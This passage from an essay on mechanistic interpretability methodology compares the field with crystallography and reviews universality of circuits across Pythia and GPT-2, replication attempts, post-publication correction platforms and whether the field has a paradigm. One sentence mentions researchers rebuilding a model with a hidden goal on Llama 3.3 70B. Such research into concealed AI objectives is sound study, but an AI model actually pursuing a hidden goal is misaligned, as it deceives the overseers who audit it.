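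### What chemistry adds

In some ways interpretability researchers are better placed than crystallographers. They can read every activation exactly, whereas crystallographers can't measure the phases. A crystallographer who holds back 5% of her reflections also gives up data that would have improved her model, but interpretability researchers can usually make as many new test sentences as they like, so they lose almost nothing by holding some back. They therefore have less excuse for reporting only the equivalent of R.

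Interpretability researchers also have fewer rules to follow than crystallographers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments. It proposes a public platform where researchers can post checks and failed results at any time, and gradually turn the most useful practices into guidelines. A validation report for circuits could begin with faithfulness on held-out templates, the range of scores across sentences and the circuit's stability under the bootstrap.

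Crystallographers can check a model against chemistry, but interpretability researchers have much weaker constraints to draw on. Before seeing any data, a crystallographer knows which atoms the protein contains, the order in which its building blocks are joined, how long the bonds between them should be, and that two atoms can't be in the same place. An interpretability researcher knows that information flows from earlier layers to later ones and that attention heads move it between positions in the text. She can also check a proposed role against the weights, as Olah and colleagues did for the curve neurons, but all this rules out much less. Nobody has a table of the circuits that training normally produces, with typical values and margins of error, and a theory of training is still far from supplying one. If a crystallographer's model contains a carbon atom with five ordinary bonds, she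 knows it is wrong however well it fits the data. A researcher who finds a circuit with 26 heads in seven classes, some of which work against the answer, has no comparable way to tell whether that is normal.

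## Do findings replicate and add up?

Crystallographers can check a new model against chemistry because carbon behaves the same way in every molecule. Interpretability researchers could do something similar if different networks contained the same features and circuits. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claimed that they do, and called this universality. It was the third of their claims, and they had less evidence for it than for the other two. They had seen curve detectors in several image classifiers of different designs, and called this evidence anecdotal.

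Olah et al. (2020), quoted in Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), describe what depends on the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models. If it is true in the strongest sense, researchers can compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every model. If it is mostly false, they will have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". AI companies now replace their main models more than once a year.

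### Single models and kinds of model

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small has learned about one instance and needs a reason to expect the same circuit in others. Psychologists face a similar problem when they draw conclusions about people in general from Western English speakers, but they know which population they want to describe. Nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be, and the existing models are the ones that companies and laboratories had some reason to build.

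It is possible to study a single object scientifically, as a doctor does when diagnosing one patient, but the doctor relies largely on knowing how other people's bodies work. A claim about one network is also harder to test severely, because every test uses the same weights that suggested the claim. There are many more ways to show that a claim about a kind of network is false, because it makes predictions about networks that nobody has trained yet.

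### Which parts recur

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the same circuits in Pythia models of different sizes and at different points in training. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model as it trained on 300 billion tokens, so researchers can watch a circuit form. Tigges and colleagues found circuits for four simple tasks, including the two-name task, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

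Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes, just before or while the models learned the two-name task. But individual heads did not keep the same function. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the model's performance hardly changed.

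To see whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers scored each of its steps. They divided the effect of interrupting the heads that were supposed to carry out a step by the effect of interrupting all the heads that could have affected the next one. If interrupting the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.2 and interrupting all the earlier heads lowers it by 2, the score is 60%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. They stayed fairly stable while the heads changed.

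This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm recurs, though a score a little above 50% means that other heads also contribute a lot. Tigges and colleagues tested for known kinds of head, so they were less likely to notice a new kind. They also studied only simple tasks and one family of models. All the models were trained on the same data, which might explain why they developed at a similar pace.

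They found one difference between GPT-2 Small and the Pythia models. In GPT-2 Small, the negative name mover heads lower the logit of the right name. Similar heads in Pythia lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps the model answer correctly. The description "a head that works against the right answer" therefore doesn't fit the Pythia heads. The description "a head that lowers a word the model already expects and that has appeared before" fits the heads in both, because the repeated name is the wrong one. A finding can fail to carry over to another model simply because the researcher described it in terms of its effect on one task.

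Hu and colleagues cite this paper and work by Merullo and colleagues, also from 2024, as evidence that algorithms are more stable than components. Merullo's group found the two-name circuit again in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model, and then studied a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads. The model named the right colour only 49.6% of the time, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers made four heads behave as they do in the two-name task. They used what they had learned from one task to repair the model's performance on another, which is more impressive than finding the same circuit again.

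### Ways of being the same

Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect two networks with the same architecture to perform a given function in the same numbered head. Trott therefore distinguishes five ways in which parts of two networks can match. His best example is the induction head, the later head in the "cat sat" circuit.

| Kind of match | Question | Induction heads |
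|---|---|---|
| Function | Do the parts do the same job? | Yes, in models of various sizes |
| Development | Do they form at a similar point in training? | Yes |
| Position | Are they at a similar depth? | Usually, relative to the number of layers |
| Relations | Do they work with the same kinds of part? | Yes, by definition |
| Configuration | Do they occupy the same region of the space of possible weights? | Not assessed |

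The match in relations adds no evidence, since researchers call something an induction head partly because of the head it works with.

Trott tested development and position on a simpler part, the previous token head. He used nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and gave the models ten English stories. Each head's score was the average share of a token's attention that goes to the token before it. If those shares are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 in a four-token sentence, the head scores 0.8.

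High scores appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores over training. The heads' locations were much less consistent. In the smallest models, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

The timings are only known to agree within a factor of about two, because the early copies of Pythia come from steps 128, 256, 512 and 1,000. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and acknowledges that he didn't test what they contribute to the models' predictions.

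*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) also found that, across training runs of the smallest Pythia model, the ability to interpret ambiguous words developed on a very similar schedule, but the layer with the heads important to it varied. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four training runs by mapping how each model responds to different kinds of token, and reported an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale shapes of the maps. It examined only one run closely and didn't explain the differences among the others.

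Researchers have found less agreement between models when they compare single neurons. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts, and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the others. This counts somewhat against the idea that neurons group things by real similarity, because such groupings should recur across models. The networks may still have more in common than this test can detect, since one model may use three neurons for something that another does with one. Comparing features from sparse autoencoders doesn't solve the problem. As *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out, two models' lists of features don't show which feature in one corresponds to which in the other, and the lists change even when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same model.

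*What, Where, and How* also reports a partial match across models that write computer code. The same programming languages share more of the internal machinery in each model, but the amount they share varies between models. A "periodic table" would therefore have to list the jobs that parts do, and perhaps the order in which networks learn them, without giving any part a fixed location.

### Repeating a published experiment

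*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls experiments on networks unusually easy to replicate. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes judging interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the paper, and its replication tasks include the circuits for handling sentences with two names, greater-than comparisons and docstrings. Rerunning the code can expose a bug or a missing setting, but the most useful replications change something, such as the input sentences or the model.

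*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) replicated a study by Ortu and colleagues, which used prompts such as "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", so that the fact a model had learned competed with the word it had just read. The original result was correct but less general than a reader might have assumed. The replication confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention heads were much less specialised, and the tendency to copy became weaker when the prompt didn't repeat the false statement word for word.

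Ferrando and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features in a small Gemma model that distinguish people and things the model knows about from those it doesn't. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar feature in a much larger Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, and it was again clearest in the middle layers. The feature separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for an ordinary probe. Vicentino then tried steering with the feature to make the model's confidence more accurate, but this produced hallucinations instead.

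Researchers can also replicate their own work before publishing it. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, registered its main predictions before running the interventions and marks which analyses came later. The researchers then repeated 102 measurements on a second collection of text. One group of 32 had suggested a symmetry in how the model handles line breaks, but they now describe this symmetry as specific to the first collection. If they had stopped after one collection, other people would probably have cited the symmetry as a fact about the model.

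The best-documented conflict between teams concerns very small networks that learn to combine permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. Lan and colleagues describe how two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, gave contradictory accounts of the algorithm. Wu and others later found that each account was partly right and that differences in method had made the two hard to compare. They then used their combined explanation to prove how accurate a network must be. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects. This was progress, since the earlier explanations had given no useful guarantee, but more than half of the networks still lacked so strong a guarantee, and the task is far simpler than language.

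These cases don't show how often interpretability findings replicate, because people choose which findings to repeat for all sorts of reasons. In 2015, psychologists published the results of repeating 100 studies, and only 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result. Interpretability has no comparable project. Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety experiments, ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026 and found that published code was sometimes incomplete or used different settings from those in the paper. The examples it has highlighted mostly concern what models do and write rather than their circuits.

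### A place to put corrections

Peer review is inconsistent and catches only some mistakes. elsiejang1's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* mentions a 2021 experiment in which a second committee rejected more than half of the papers the first had recommended for special attention. Lan and colleagues argue that much of the useful checking happens after publication, in forum threads, chat servers and private messages that most people never see.

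The public platform they propose would collect such checks and also record which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each claim depends on. Suppose ten papers rely on the claim that a certain attention head is a name mover, and someone shows that it isn't. At present, each reader has to find this out separately. With such a record, all ten papers could carry a warning the same day.

Lan and colleagues point to biology, where reporting an agreed minimum of information about each microarray experiment (which measures the activity of many genes at once) lets other people interpret and repeat it. They want their guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Their main example only partly supports the case for the platform, though, because three ordinary papers resolved the dispute about permutations without it. Incentives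 are a harder problem, since a careful replication earns little credit and Lan and colleagues concede that the platform would be of little use unless many people took part.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

Some of the field's most striking findings concern Claude, whose weights are private. For instance, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models can sometimes detect when a researcher adds the direction for a concept to their activations. The best models did so in about 20% of trials.

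*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an attempt to repeat this on a large open model from Meta. Llama detected nothing in 400 trials, and the result was the same at four layers. If those trials were independent, the true detection rate is very likely below 1%, so chance can't explain the difference from the original result.

The difference could come from Claude's size, which Anthropic doesn't disclose, or from the training Anthropic gives its models after they learn to predict text. The post tentatively favours a combination of the two. The new code might also have failed to reproduce some detail of the method. A researcher would normally test for this by first running the code on the original system, here Claude, to see whether it finds the effect there, but outsiders can't do that.

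Open models allow a less direct check. In 2025 Anthropic released tools for drawing attribution graphs of open models, and other researchers have used Llama 3.3 70B to rebuild the model with a hidden goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings, so a student can repeat them in an afternoon. This work can show that a method finds similar things in models anyone can inspect, but it can't confirm that a particular mechanism exists in Claude. It is evidence about Claude only to the extent that networks resemble one another. Private weights therefore make universality both more important and harder to study. Crystallographers had a similar problem until they began to require the measured reflections along with each structure.

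### Does the field have a paradigm?

Thomas Kuhn called a science's shared concepts, methods and standards its paradigm. He thought a new field starts without one, and *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* summarises his view of research at this stage as little more than collecting facts at random. Once people agree on a paradigm, they can solve puzzles within it, which Kuhn called normal science. Results that don't fit, or anomalies, pile up until the field enters a crisis and adopts a new paradigm. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described interpretability as still without a paradigm, and many people have repeated this.

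Sharkey (2025) disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He thinks the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and earlier research on neural networks. It took from them the idea that a network represents things by patterns across many neurons, and the practices of looking for the inputs that most activate a neuron and of damaging a part to learn its function.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two waves. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and showed that networks contain neurons people can interpret, with polysemantic neurons as its anomaly. The second began in 2022, when researchers proposed superposition as an explanation for these neurons and sparse autoencoders as a remedy. It has anomalies too: nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, larger autoencoders split features into finer ones, and models represent some concepts as circles.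 In his view, Google DeepMind's results on detecting harmful prompts brought on a crisis.

Sharkey suggests that a third wave of research might split up a network's weights instead of its activations. The pieces would have to add up to the original weights, and each input should need only a few of them. For example, if one piece stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it shouldn't change the answer to a question about tax. Sharkey's team works on this method, and he says it doesn't yet work well enough on large networks to show that it is useful.

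His history fits the events well. The later argument over neuron 4e:55 complicates the supposed crisis, because if Cammarata is right, some of the mixing that the second wave set out to explain was not there. But *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* also concedes that whether interpretability has a paradigm depends on where the field's boundaries are drawn. It has one as a branch of neuroscience, but may not have one as a branch of machine learning, where its practitioners have had to argue for their basic concepts and methods.

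A commenter objected that Sharkey's history leaves out most research on explaining AI from outside the mechanistic community. On this view, the word "mechanistic" set the new work apart from older methods with known weaknesses, and the new methods then failed in the same ways.

*Mechanistic?* (2024), by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, traces the split between two research communities. Researchers working on language had studied the insides of networks for years and had held a regular workshop on the subject since 2018. A separate community formed around image classifiers, AI safety and online forums, and used its own name for its work. *Mechanistic interpretability*, an encyclopedia article, lists the four meanings that Saphra and Wiegreffe found for the term. The two technical meanings are research on causal mechanisms and any research on a model's internals. The two cultural meanings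 are work by people in the newer community and all interpretability research. Someone who studies causal mechanisms can therefore be excluded when the term refers only to the newer community.

The complaint about repeated errors has some support. Researchers learned in 2018 to test saliency maps on networks with random weights, but no one broadly tested autoencoders' description scores this way until 2025. A satirical song on a Stanford web page, *Methodological disaster zone*, mocks the field for ignoring SPINE, a 2018 method that used sparse autoencoders to make word embeddings readable. But the field was never completely separate from earlier research. Sharkey himself traces sparse autoencoders to neuroscience research of the 1990s, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats work from the 1980s and 1990s as part of the field's history.

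The label matters mainly because people use it to decide what to excuse. If the field has no paradigm, loose exploration is normal and nobody should expect settled standards. If it has had one for decades, its researchers should know the older literature and treat anomalies as evidence against their assumptions. In either case, researchers should still test their findings on a second model.

### Signs of accumulation

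One sign that findings add up would be successful predictions about new models, made before anyone looks inside them. Trott's results already suggest one. In Pythia, previous-token heads appear after about 1,000 steps and 2 billion tokens. Every Pythia model trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so nobody can tell whether the number of steps or the number of tokens matters. In a family that trains on 4.2 million tokens per step, the heads should appear after about 500 steps if tokens matter and after about 1,000 if steps do. A researcher could publish her prediction and then check it on any open family with enough saved checkpoints. If the heads first appeared at 5,000 steps, that would count against both ideas.

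Agreement between teams would also be evidence for a finding, provided that the teams don't share the same sources of error. Tigges and colleagues generated their two-name sentences with Wang and colleagues' program, so any peculiarity of those sentences could affect both studies. Many groups also use the same software and the same few small models. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the second team wrote its own prompts, used a different kind of intervention, and didn't know which attention heads the first team had found.

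Researchers could also measure whether corrections spread by taking 100 recent papers that rely on a disputed result and counting how many mention the dispute. AxBench, a 2025 comparison of steering methods, would be a good place to start. It found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and people often cite it against them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, which they call a partial rebuttal. A paper that now cites only one of these results to argue for or against autoencoders leaves out relevant evidence.
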